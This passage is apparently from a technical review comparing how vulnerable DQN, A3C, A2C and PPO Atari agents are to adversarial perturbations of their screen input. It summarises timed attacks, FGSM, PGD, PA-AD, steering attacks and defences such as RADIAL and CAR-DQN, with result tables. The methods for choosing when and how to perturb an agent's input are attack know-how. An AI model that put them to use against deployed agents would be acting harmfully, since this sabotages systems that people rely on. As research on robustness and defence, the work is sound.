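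The value-guided schedule works because the critic's estimate is high when the agent is about to score, and a mistake at that moment does more harm. The attacker needs access to the critic. The threshold of 1.4 suits this agent and game, and an attacker would need a new one for another game, where the estimates have a different scale.

Lin and colleagues time their attack by how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. For A3C, they subtract the probability of the least likely action from that of the most likely one:

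c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

The attacker attacks only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. For DQN, Lin and colleagues apply the same softmax to the Q-values as Huang and colleagues. The same threshold is not equivalent for the two algorithms. An A3C agent that gives "up" a probability of 0.95 and "down" 0.01 has c(s) = 0.94. A DQN agent with two actions whose Q-values are 1.0 and 0.8 has c(s) = 0.10, even if the choice matters just as much. Lin and colleagues therefore tried several thresholds and compared the agents by the share of time steps attacked.

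On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues made stronger perturbations than FGSM's with a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which uses repeated optimisation to find a small change that leads to a chosen wrong answer. They chose the agent's least preferred action and stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007, just under two brightness levels.

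They also tried to steer agents instead of just disrupting them. A separate network learned to predict future screens from a sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm used it to search for actions leading to a target screen. The attacker then perturbed each frame so that the agent took the next planned action. This "enchanting attack" worked on both DQN and A3C agents. For targets less than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

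Later attacks needed even fewer frames. Qu and colleagues chose frames by the entropy of the action probabilities and fooled a DQN agent on Breakout by attacking about 1% of frames. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that estimates the long-term damage of each possible attack and needs only two steps in Pong or Breakout. Two wrong moves cannot lose a whole game of Pong, so this figure most likely refers to losing one ball.

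A recent comparison is less favourable to timed attacks. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both timed attacks from 2017, as well as FGSM on every step, against newly trained agents and averaged ten runs. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 length to 1.5, which is about 0.009 per input if spread evenly. The table gives the average returns on the four games that Lin and colleagues also used.

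| Game | Agent | No attack | FGSM, every step | Timed by value (Kos and Song) | Timed by preference (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | −18.4 | −17.9 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | −20.4 | −19.4 | −10.8 |
| Seaquest | DQN | 2,385 | 17 | 89 | 150 |
| Seaquest | A3C | 2,857 | 65 | 158 | 222 |
| Qbert | DQN | 17,891 | 165 | 678 | 543 |
| Qbert | A3C | 21,840 | 189 | 543 | 569 |
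| Chopper Command | DQN | 3,556 | 401 | 770 | 1,181 |
| Chopper Command | A3C | 3,864 | 468 | 778 | 1,098 |

In all 16 comparisons, the agent scored more points under the timed attack than under FGSM applied at every step. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the critical moments. On Breakout, which is not in the table, the value-timed attack did slightly more damage than FGSM to both the DQN and the A3C agent. Timed attacks are still very damaging for the number of frames they change, but the claim that attacking a quarter of the steps works as well as attacking all of them does not seem to hold in general.

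### Which algorithm was weaker

Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. Under the timed attack, DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents "in most games except Pong". Because A3C generally scores higher than DQN on Atari games, they suggest that stronger agents may also be more robust, and they mention a similar finding for image classifiers.

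A different group using a different attack also found DQN weaker overall, which supports Huang and colleagues' finding. The two studies' results conflict on Pong, however, which was one of the three games where Huang and colleagues saw DQN's disadvantage most clearly.

The way Lin and colleagues measured robustness may explain the exception. They considered an agent more robust if it collected more reward under attack. If an A3C agent that normally scores 3,000 and a DQN agent that normally scores 2,000 each lost 90% of their reward, they would keep 300 and 200 points, and the A3C agent would look more robust despite losing the same share. Pong largely avoids this problem because both algorithms usually score close to the maximum of 21, and it was the only game where DQN did not look less robust. The finding could therefore partly reflect A3C's higher normal scores, which would also produce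 the link between strength and robustness that Lin and colleagues propose.

The networks also differed. Lin and colleagues gave each algorithm the network from its original paper, while Huang and colleagues used one network for all. Lin and colleagues do not say how many agents they trained for each game, so chance differences between agents could also have played a part.

In the 2026 results for the same timed attack, neither agent consistently did better. On Pong, the DQN agent did worse than the A3C agent (−17.9 against −10.8), the opposite of what one would expect from Lin and colleagues. The DQN agent also kept less of its normal return on Seaquest (6% against 8%), but it kept more on Qbert (3.0% against 2.6%) and Chopper Command (33% against 28%).

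Even taken together, the single-algorithm studies cannot show whether DQN or A3C is more vulnerable, because their measurements cannot be converted into each other. Kos and Song measured how much score an A3C agent lost on small screens at a stated perturbation budget. Behzadan and Munir counted how often a DQN agent changed its action, in a different Pong game and at an unstated budget.

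## DQN and A2C under budgets far below one brightness level

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Sun Yat-sen University ran the FGSM attack from the 2017 comparison on newly trained agents, with budgets as small as a twentieth of one brightness level. They attacked vanilla DQN agents on seven Atari games and vanilla A2C agents on six. They call the attack MinBest because it minimises the probability of the agent's preferred action. They wanted to compare MinBest with other attacks, including a new one of their own, and did not use the experiment to rank the two algorithms. However, five games appear in both sets, so the results also bear on whether DQN agents are more fragile.

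### The agents and their scores under MinBest

The DQN agents trained for 6 million frames and the A2C agents for 10 million. Both networks begin with the same three convolutional layers and receive four stacked frames scaled from 0 to 1. The DQN agents used Double DQN and prioritised replay, which samples stored frames more often when the network's estimates for them were further off. During the attacks, the DQN agents always took the action with the highest Q-value, while the A2C agents sampled actions from their probabilities.

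Sun and colleagues averaged every return over 1,000 episodes, a hundred times as many as Huang and colleagues. The A2C agent's score on Pong under attack varied by 8 points from one episode to the next, so the average is uncertain by only about 0.25 points. The published spread doesn't include variation between separately trained agents, and another DQN agent with different starting weights might have scored quite differently.

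The table shows the five shared games.

| Game | DQN budget | DQN return, no attack | DQN return, MinBest | A2C budget | A2C return, no attack | A2C return, MinBest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 |
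| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 0.001 | 258 | 139 |

Only the A2C agent on Seaquest was attacked with a budget above one brightness level. Of the 13 budgets in the full experiment, 11 are below half a level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase the perturbations.

As a control, Sun and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each input by the full budget. In 12 of the 13 cases, this changed the return by less than 5%. The exception was the DQN agent on Seaquest, which lost 23% of its return under random changes of an eighth of a brightness level. The A2C agent on the same game lost none of its return under random changes ten times as large.

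### Reading across unequal budgets

In all five shared games, the attacker had a larger budget against the A2C agent than against the DQN agent, by a factor of between 1.3 (Alien and Tutankham) and 10 (Seaquest). This does not affect comparisons between attacks on the same agent, but it makes comparisons between the two agents indirect. On Seaquest, for example, the A2C agent kept a smaller share of its return than the DQN agent, but the attacker could change each of its inputs by ten times as much.

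If Sun and colleagues picked intermediate budgets, where differences between attacks show up, the larger budgets for A2C suggest that its agents were harder to disrupt than the DQN agents. This is weak evidence, because it relies on a guess about how they chose the budgets.

A firmer inference is possible if a larger budget never helps the victim. This is certain for the best possible attack, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. It isn't guaranteed for FGSM, which always takes the full step and may overshoot, but overshooting is less likely when the steps are this small. The available comparisons are also consistent with this assumption. Sun's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, reports that MinBest attacks on vanilla DQN agents did more damage at 3/255 than at 1/255 on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist.

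Under this assumption, an A2C agent that lost less than the DQN agent at a larger budget would also have lost less at the DQN agent's budget. This settles the comparison on three games. The A2C agent finished with the higher score on Pong, and it kept a larger share of its return on Alien (66% against 50%) and Tutankham (54% against 13%). The comparison remains open on RoadRunner and Seaquest, where the A2C agent lost the larger share of its return but also faced the larger budget.

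The A2C agents always faced the larger attack budget, so these results can show that a DQN agent was weaker than an A2C agent, but not the reverse.

Sun and colleagues also varied the budget on three games for each algorithm: Boxing, Pong and RoadRunner for DQN, and Pong, Breakout and Seaquest for A2C. Pong is the only game in both sets, and both Pong sweeps run from 0 to 0.001. The paper plots the results as curves without listing values, so the only exact numbers are the two in the table. If the damage grows with the budget, those two numbers imply that the DQN agent scored −10 or less and the A2C agent −4 or more at every budget from 0.0002 to 0.0005, so the DQN agent was at least six points worse at any given budget in that range.

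This matches what Huang and colleagues found on Pong but contradicts Lin and colleagues, who found that DQN looked weaker on every game they tested except Pong. However, this compares only one DQN agent with one A2C agent, and DQN agents can differ a lot. The DQN agent in Sun's dissertation, which received single frames instead of stacks of four, averaged −7.4 on Pong under MinBest at 1/255. The earlier DQN agent did worse, scoring −10, even though the attack's budget was 20 times smaller. Two DQN agents from the same laboratory thus differed at least as much under this attack as the DQN and A2C agents did.

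### Attacks that plan ahead

MinBest attacks each frame separately, without accounting for where the agent will end up as a result. Russo and Proutiere had raised this objection in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019), pointing out that FGSM-based attacks are not explicitly designed to minimise the agent's reward.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door ends the game with 6 points. The right door leads to a second room, where a good move earns 10 points and a bad move earns nothing. The agent goes right with probability 0.7, and in the second room it makes the good move with probability 0.7. The second room is then worth 7 points, so the right door is the better choice. Without an attack the agent averages

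0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7

Suppose an attacker can shift up to 0.3 of the probability at each choice. MinBest makes the better action less likely both times. The agent goes right with probability 0.4 and then makes the good move with probability 0.4, so the second room is worth only 4 points. The average falls to

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2

An attacker who plans ahead knows that its attack in the second room will make that room worth less than the left door. It therefore pushes the agent through the right door with probability 1, and the average falls to 4. At the first choice, MinBest helps the agent by steering it towards the safe 6 points.

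Sun and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that even a perfect MinBest attack is not always the strongest attack. They construct similar counterexamples for three other one-frame attacks: one that makes the worst action more likely, one that minimises the expected Q-value of the agent's choice, and MaxDiff, which moves the action probabilities as far as possible in any direction.

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn a long-term attack, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. The direct version, SA-RL, trains a network to output the perturbation itself, which on Atari means choosing 28,224 numbers at every decision. After as much training as the new attack received, SA-RL did little more damage than random noise in almost every case. For example, the DQN agent on Pong still scored 20 out of 21.

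The new attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), has two components. A network called the director takes the observation and chooses how to change the victim's behavior. The actor, which is unrelated to the actor in A2C, then computes the perturbation with a single FGSM step. Only the director needs training, and its task is much smaller. Against a DQN agent, it picks which of at most 18 actions to force. Against an A2C agent, it picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, which takes one number per action.

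Sun and colleagues trained the directors with ACKTR, for 5 million frames against each DQN agent and 10 million against each A2C agent. The attacker needs the victim's weights and about as much play as the victim needed to learn the game. After this training, PA-AD uses the same budget as MinBest and one gradient calculation per decision.

Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD would be the strongest possible attack within its budget if its director and actor were both perfect. In practice neither is, and the approximation is cruder for A2C. For DQN, the actor tries to raise the target action above all others, which is also the goal in the theory. For A2C, the theory requires the largest possible shift exactly in the director's direction, but the actor maximises a weighted sum of the shift's size and its agreement with that direction. If A2C appears more robust than DQN under PA-AD, part of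 the difference could therefore come from a weaker attack on A2C.

PA-AD is still in use, though not always in its original form. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that learn a model of their environment, describes PA-AD as a policy that outputs the perturbation directly, which is closer to SA-RL. He and colleagues' 2026 attack also accounts for long-term effects, using recorded play to learn how each perturbation's long-run effect compares with that of an average one.

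### Does the order survive a stronger attacker?

PA-AD reduced the return further than MinBest in all 13 cases. The DQN agents fell to the lowest possible score on Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham at budgets below a fifth of a brightness level. The table treats unequal budgets as before, so "undecided" means that the A2C agent lost the larger share, but under a larger budget.

| Game | DQN return, PA-AD | A2C return, PA-AD | Weaker agent under MinBest | Weaker agent under PA-AD |
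|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | −13 | DQN | DQN |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 2,773 | undecided | DQN |
| Seaquest | 2,304 | 4 | undecided | undecided |
| Alien | 256 | 507 | DQN | DQN |
| Tutankham | 0 | 71 | DQN | DQN |

The stronger attack did not reverse the order in any game, and it settled which agent was weaker in RoadRunner. There the DQN agent lost its entire score at a budget of 0.0005, while the A2C agent still scored some points at 0.002. Sun and colleagues attribute the fragility of DQN agents partly to a training loss that does not push the Q-values of different actions apart. However, with only five games, DQN would be weaker in at least four of them 19% of the time even if each agent were equally likely to be the weaker one in each game.

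On BankHeist, Sun and colleagues attacked a vanilla A2C agent at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, and Sun later attacked a vanilla DQN agent at the same budgets, so the two agents can be compared. Each return is an average over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Budget | DQN return (1,308 without attack) | A2C return (1,228 without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinBest | 1/255 | 210 | 972 |
| MinBest | 3/255 | 119 | 697 |
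| PA-AD | 1/255 | 213 | 436 |
| PA-AD | 3/255 | 102 | 284 |

The DQN agent did worse in all four comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. Under MinBest at 1/255, the A2C agent kept 79% of its return and the DQN agent 16%. Under PA-AD, a stronger attack, the A2C agent kept 36% and the DQN agent still kept 16%. PA-AD more than tripled the A2C agent's loss but made no difference to the DQN agent, because MinBest had already done nearly all the damage it could. Testing only with FGSM would have made the A2C agent look fairly robust at one brightness level.

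The DQN agent also received only one frame as input, while the A2C agent received four. By the rough linear estimate, having more inputs to change helps an attacker, so this difference should have made the DQN agent harder to attack.

A stronger attack can also reveal a difference between DQN and A3C agents that FGSM-style attacks miss. Sun and colleagues tested a DQN agent and an A3C agent that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. Both agents always took their top-scoring action, so neither sampled its actions, and every attack used 30 PGD steps. On BankHeist at 3/255, MinBest left both agents with 76% of their normal return, while PA-AD left the DQN agent with 37% and the A3C agent with 73%. On RoadRunner at the same budget, PA-AD cut the DQN agent from 39,102 points to 1,366, while the A3C agent kept 29,768 of its 30,854. Because these agents had special training,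 their results do not carry over to vanilla agents, but they do show that two agents can tie under a one-frame attack and still differ under a stronger one.

Ordinary PGD can be stronger than PA-AD against vanilla DQN agents. In Sun's tests at 3/255, ten steps of PGD, which does not plan ahead, reduced the DQN agents to −21 on Pong and to zero on Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, while PA-AD left them with −19, 4.7, 102 and 203 on the same games. This is probably because the PA-AD actor takes only one gradient step, so it sometimes fails to force the action the director chose. PA-AD attacks on A2C agents have the same limit, so those agents' remaining returns may overstate their robustness. The 2021 results for vanilla A2C agents on BankHeist do not list PGD as a separate attack, so they do not show how much of the A2C agent's lead would remain under PGD.

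The repository *PA-AD*, from Furong Huang's Lab at UMD, contains trained DQN and A2C victims and the attackers trained against them. Anyone with a graphics card could use it to run MinBest, PGD and PA-AD on both kinds of agent at the same budgets and test the order on RoadRunner and Seaquest.

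## An A3C agent that withstood attacks that defeat DQN

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked vanilla DQN and A3C agents at budgets of one, three and five brightness levels. At a budget of one level, the DQN agents lost almost every point under attack, while the A3C agents were barely affected. These agents were baselines in an experiment that mainly tested RADIAL, a training method that makes agents harder to attack.

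The attack applied ten-step PGD to every frame. It was untargeted, so it pushed the agent away from its preferred action without aiming for a particular alternative. The table shows the average returns of the two vanilla agents on the three games that both had learned.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115 |
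| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.85 |
| Pong | A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.85 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |

A fourth game, Freeway, has no A3C result because the agent did not learn to play it. The DQN agent on Freeway fell from 33.9 points to 0 at 1/255.

At 1/255, the A3C agent's losses were small enough to be chance. On RoadRunner it lost 3,380 points, about 1.5 times the combined standard error of the two averages, and on BankHeist it lost 6.5 points, well within the error. At 3/255 it kept 48% of its return on BankHeist and 9% on RoadRunner, but still won every point on Pong. At 5/255 it kept 10% on BankHeist and 1% on RoadRunner, and lost heavily on Pong too. A vanilla A3C agent therefore also fails under these attacks, but at a budget several times larger than the one that defeats DQN.

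### How comparable the two agents were

Each average covers 20 runs. These appear to be games played by one trained agent, so the standard errors leave out variation between separately trained agents.

During the test, the A3C agent always took its most probable action, so randomness in its play cannot explain its advantage. Both agents received a single greyscale screen of 84 by 84 pixels instead of a stack of four, so the attacker could change 7,056 inputs per decision.

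Oikarinen and colleagues trained the A3C agents themselves but used vanilla DQN agents that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had trained and published for *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The A3C agents trained for 20 million steps and the DQN agents for 6 million. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their BankHeist agent over 50 episodes, the same kind of attack cut its score from 1,308 to 56.

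The two networks also differ. DQN's has three convolutional layers, the first two of which shrink the image by moving their filters several pixels at a time. A3C's has four, each followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Oikarinen and colleagues say this pooling and A3C's more random training probably explain its resistance, but they did not test either one separately.

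Results for A2C suggest that robustness depends heavily on the network or the set-up. In the 2021 experiments by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, an A2C agent's score dropped to −4 on Pong under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.0005. Oikarinen's A3C agent still won 21 to 0 under a ten-step attack with a budget of 3/255, more than 20 times as large. On RoadRunner, the A2C agent kept 27% of its return at 0.002, while the A3C agent kept 90% at about 0.004. A2C and A3C are almost the same algorithm, so the difference more likely comes from the A2C agent's different network, four-frame input and sampled actions.

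The vanilla BankHeist DQN agent in Sun's dissertation is very likely the same network as the one from Zhang and colleagues, since both scored 1,308 without an attack and received single frames. If so, its poor results under FGSM in that dissertation and under PGD here are not independent evidence that DQN is fragile.

### The Greedy Worst-Case Reward

A better attack might succeed where PGD failed, so the ideal measure of robustness is the lowest return that any sequence of perturbations within the budget could cause. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that calculating this is impractical, because finding the worst perturbation for even one screen is computationally hard and the number of possible games grows exponentially with their length.

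They therefore use bounds on the network's outputs. For a given screen and budget, a verification method calculates a lower and an upper limit for each output, and no perturbation within the budget can push the output outside them. One could then play out every sequence of actions that these limits allow and record the lowest score, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. If both the agent and the game are deterministic, no attack within the budget can make the score lower. But two possible actions at each of 80 steps already give 2⁸⁰ sequences to check.

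The Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows only one of these sequences:

1. Compute the network's output for each action on the true screen, with its lower and upper limits.
2. Find the highest of the lower limits. Every action whose upper limit reaches that value counts as possible, because an attack might make it rank first.
3. Of the possible actions, play the one with the lowest output on the true screen.
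4. Add the reward to the total and repeat on the next screen until the game ends.

Suppose that a Pong agent's Q-values are 2.0 for "up", 1.6 for "stay" and 0.5 for "down", with these limits:

| Action | Q-value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Down | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The highest lower limit is 1.5, which "stay" can reach but "down" cannot, so GWC plays "stay". The calculation is the same for an A3C agent, except that it uses action probabilities instead of Q-values. GWC needs no attacker and only one pass through the game.

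On this measure, at a budget of 1/255, the vanilla A3C agent scored 0.5 on BankHeist, −21 on Pong and 0 on RoadRunner, while the vanilla DQN agent scored 0, −21 and 0. These scores are nearly identical, although PGD at the same budget left the A3C agent almost unharmed and defeated the DQN agent.

A low GWC score does not prove that a successful attack exists, because the limits on the outputs may be much wider than their true range. This can happen with interval bound propagation, the method that Oikarinen and colleagues use in training, because it computes a range for each unit separately and ignores how the units move together. If an attacker can shift an input of 0.50 by up to 0.01 in either direction, a unit that multiplies it by 10 lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and a unit that multiplies it by −10 lies between −5.1 and −4.9. A third unit that adds the two is always 0, but the method gives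 it a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Such errors build up from layer to layer, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that the limits can be loose for networks without robust training. If the limits in the Pong example were three points above and below each Q-value, all three actions would count as possible and GWC would play "down". An agent that always plays its lowest-rated action will do terribly at Pong, even if no real perturbation could make it play that way.

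PGD and GWC together still give a rough range for the true worst-case return. Because PGD is a real attack, the worst case can be no higher than the return under PGD. For the vanilla DQN agent on BankHeist at 1/255, the worst case lies between 0 and 29.5, so the agent is certainly fragile. For the A3C agent, it lies between about 0 and 1,102.5, a range too wide to show that the agent is robust. A stronger attack might well lower the return further, as PA-AD did against a vanilla A2C agent on the same game. Oikarinen and colleagues did not run a comparable attack on their A3C agent.

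GWC can also be too optimistic, because the action that step 3 picks as worst at that moment may not lead to the lowest final score. Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with the full search on the first 80 steps of Freeway, using a robustly trained agent. The two agreed in every episode at three of five budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too optimistic in the remaining three. Because the check covers only a short stretch of one game and a network with tight limits, it is weak evidence of how accurate GWC is for vanilla agents.

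### Training DQN agents to resist

Between 2019 and 2021, three groups removed most of the fragility by changing the training loss, while their agents still chose actions by Q-value. This suggests that learning Q-values does not in itself cause most of the fragility.

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split their agent, RS-DQN, into two networks. One learns Q-values in the usual way. The other, the student, plays the game and learns to choose the same action as the first network even when its own input is perturbed. After only 4 million frames of training, their vanilla DQN agent's score on RoadRunner fell from 9,407 to 0 under four PGD steps at about 1/255, while RS-DQN's fell from 11,920 to 9,293. On Pong, the vanilla agent's score fell from 20.2 to −20.7 and RS-DQN's from 16.7 to 15.9.

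They also trained a version with provable guarantees. On average, its chosen action was guaranteed not to change under any perturbation of up to 1.1 to 2.0 brightness levels, depending on the game. For vanilla DQN, this guaranteed range was practically zero. The guarantee reduced scores, especially on Pong, where the provable agent averaged only 5.1 points without any attack.

Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss. Their agent, SA-DQN, looks for the perturbed screen s′ on which a rival action b does best against the original choice a*, and the training reduces

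max( max [Q(s′, b) − Q(s′, a*)], −c )

where c is a small positive constant. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c on every perturbed screen within the budget. One version of the method searches for the worst screen with PGD, and another uses calculated limits like those in GWC. The second version kept 1,232 of its 1,235 points on BankHeist at 1/255 and all of its score on Pong. Fifty PGD steps did no more damage than ten.

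The same experiment also covers the retraining method of Behzadan and Munir, who had tested it only with FGSM. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents this way, with half of the frames under attack, and then attacked them with ten-step PGD at 1/255. These agents scored −21 on Pong, 0 on Freeway, 9 on BankHeist and 14 on RoadRunner. The vanilla agent scored higher on BankHeist, with 56. Training a DQN agent on perturbed screens was not enough to protect it, and the loss itself had to change.

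RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, adjusts the loss in another way. For each rival action b it takes the difference D between the Q-value of the agent's action a and that of b, and adds

D × max(0, upper limit of b − lower limit of a + D/2)

to the loss. The factor D means that a swap between two nearly equal actions costs little, while a swap to a much worse one costs a lot. The term D/2 demands a safety margin between the limits. In the Pong example above, "stay" has D = 0.4 and adds 0.4 × (2.0 − 1.5 + 0.2) = 0.28. "Down" has D = 1.5 and adds 1.5 × (0.9 − 1.5 + 0.75) = 0.225, even though no perturbation could make it rank first, because its distance from "up" is smaller than the margin requires.

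Oikarinen and colleagues made RADIAL-DQN by training Zhang and colleagues' vanilla networks, which had failed at 1/255, for another 4.5 million steps. The table shows RADIAL-DQN's returns at 1/255 on two games, under PGD and on GWC.

| Agent | BankHeist, PGD | BankHeist, GWC | RoadRunner, PGD | RoadRunner, GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vanilla A3C | 1,102.5 | 0.5 | 31,040 | 0 |
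| SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,196.5 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 975 | 851.5 | 31,960 | 31,885 |

Both robustly trained DQN agents outscored the vanilla A3C agent under attack, and RADIAL-DQN did so at every budget on BankHeist and RoadRunner. On Pong, RADIAL-DQN kept all 21 points up to 5/255, where the vanilla A3C agent had collapsed. RS-DQN looks much weaker in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison, with 191 points on BankHeist and 5,753 on RoadRunner. However, it had trained for less time, and those scores are for a version that Fischer and colleagues had also attacked during training. The version they had not attacked during training kept 9,293 points on RoadRunner.

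SA-DQN's result on RoadRunner also shows that a GWC of 0 does not prove an agent is fragile. The agent kept nearly its whole score under every PGD attack at 1/255, but only 20,170 points at 3/255, so its margin of robustness was small.

When both algorithms were trained with RADIAL, neither consistently did better. Under attacks of size 5/255, RADIAL-DQN kept 88% of its return on BankHeist and RADIAL-A3C kept 69%. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN kept 54% and RADIAL-A3C kept 91%, and on Pong neither lost a point. The weakness of vanilla DQN is therefore not inherent in learning Q-values. It comes at least partly from a loss that does nothing to keep the ranking of actions stable when the screen changes slightly. These results do not show that vanilla DQN and vanilla A3C would be equally fragile in the same network.

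The defence also depends on its settings. When Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the margin from D/2 to D/4, the RoadRunner agent's normal return fell from 44,495 to 20,385. With a margin of 3D/4, it scored 4,870 with or without an attack. A RoadRunner agent trained with an alternative loss, which directly limits the worst possible training error, scored 40,815 normally but 4,240 under an attack of size 1/255.

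### Retests since 2024

Recent comparisons of defended Atari agents nearly always use DQN, and they test policy-gradient methods using PPO on simulated robots. They therefore update the DQN results but not the vanilla A3C result.

The fullest retest is in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), which covers four games with 50 episodes each. It tests the released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents and the newer WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN. WocaR-DQN also learns an estimate of the worst return an attack could cause, and CAR-DQN is the paper's own method. At 1/255, vanilla DQN scored −21 on Pong, 0 on Freeway and RoadRunner, and 22 on BankHeist. The four defended agents, in the versions trained with calculated limits, kept at least 96% of their normal returns under both PGD and MinBest. At 5/255, their results diverged. The table gives the lower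 of each agent's returns under the two attacks.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | −21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | −19.6 | 27.7 | 1,030 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 4.9 | 29.0 | 733 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.6 | 29.0 | 1,041 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 21 | 27.6 | 1,191 | 15,592 |

No defended agent did best on all four games. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also found that the released RADIAL-DQN agents did well on Atari at small attack budgets and failed at large ones. All the defended agents in the table started from the same vanilla networks that Zhang and colleagues released, so the collapses of vanilla DQN reported in 2020, 2021 and 2025 are largely repeat measurements of the same result.

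On Pong, the RADIAL-DQN agent scored the full 21 points under ten-step PGD at 5/255, as Oikarinen and colleagues had reported, but only 4.9 under MinBest. On BankHeist it scored 1,093 under PGD and 733 under MinBest. Multi-step PGD is usually the stronger attack, but here it overstated the agent's robustness.

CAR-DQN first appeared in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024). Ordinary DQN is trained to keep the average difference between its Q-values and their targets small over the screens it visits. That average can be small even if the error is large on a few rare screens, and those screens can be so close to almost every ordinary one that an attacker can reach them with a tiny change to the image. The 2025 paper proves that such a case exists and that limiting the largest error instead of the average prevents it. CAR-DQN therefore gives the most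 weight in each training batch to the examples with the largest worst-case error. The same argument applies to methods that learn action probabilities, including PPO, so it gives no reason to expect value-based agents to be more fragile than the others.

A defence may also look stronger than it is because the attack does not fit it. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, built a DQN agent that adds random noise to many copies of each screen, cleans each copy with a separate network and takes the action most copies favour. They attacked it with a perturbation limit of 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness levels. Under ordinary PGD, the agent kept 32.0 of 34.0 points on Freeway and 17,740 of 47,480 on RoadRunner. When they accounted for the noise in calculating the attack, it kept 6.6 points on Freeway and none on RoadRunner, though it still scored 18.4 on Pong.

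Tests that use learned attackers have a similar problem. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou trained 2,328 attackers against each of their PPO agents on simulated robots, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often failed against another, so a test with only a few attackers can make an agent look more robust than it is.

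The newest attacks have no pixel budget. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a DQN agent that cleans its input with a diffusion model, a kind of network that turns noise into realistic images. On Freeway this agent still scored 29.0 under PGD with a budget of 15/255, three times the largest that Oikarinen and colleagues used. Their new attack uses another diffusion model to replace the true screen with a realistic but false one. It cut the same agent's score to 10.6, and on Pong it brought SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN to −20.8 or lower. Even a perfect player would lose at Pong if the screen showed the ball in the wrong place, so scores under this attack measure a network's response to small changes less well than scores under PGD do.

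## PPO compared with A2C, ACKTR and DQN

PPO and ACKTR are missing from the 2017 ranking because both papers came out in the summer after Huang and colleagues published their comparison. The evidence on PPO comes from five later studies, three on Atari and two on simpler control tasks, with attacks ranging from FGSM to changing a single pixel. Only one included an attack on an ACKTR agent.

### TRPO and PPO in a 2026 retest

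The 2026 experiments by He and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2017 comparison by Huang and colleagues. He's group ran white-box FGSM against DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents on six games, including all four from 2017. As in 2017, every algorithm used the small 2013 network with four stacked frames as input. No other retest of TRPO on Atari seems to exist.

On Pong, FGSM reduced the TRPO agent's score from 20.6 to −20.5 and the PPO agent's from 21.0 to −19.6. The DQN and A3C agents also ended near −20. The table shows how much of its normal return each agent kept on the other five games.

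| Game | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
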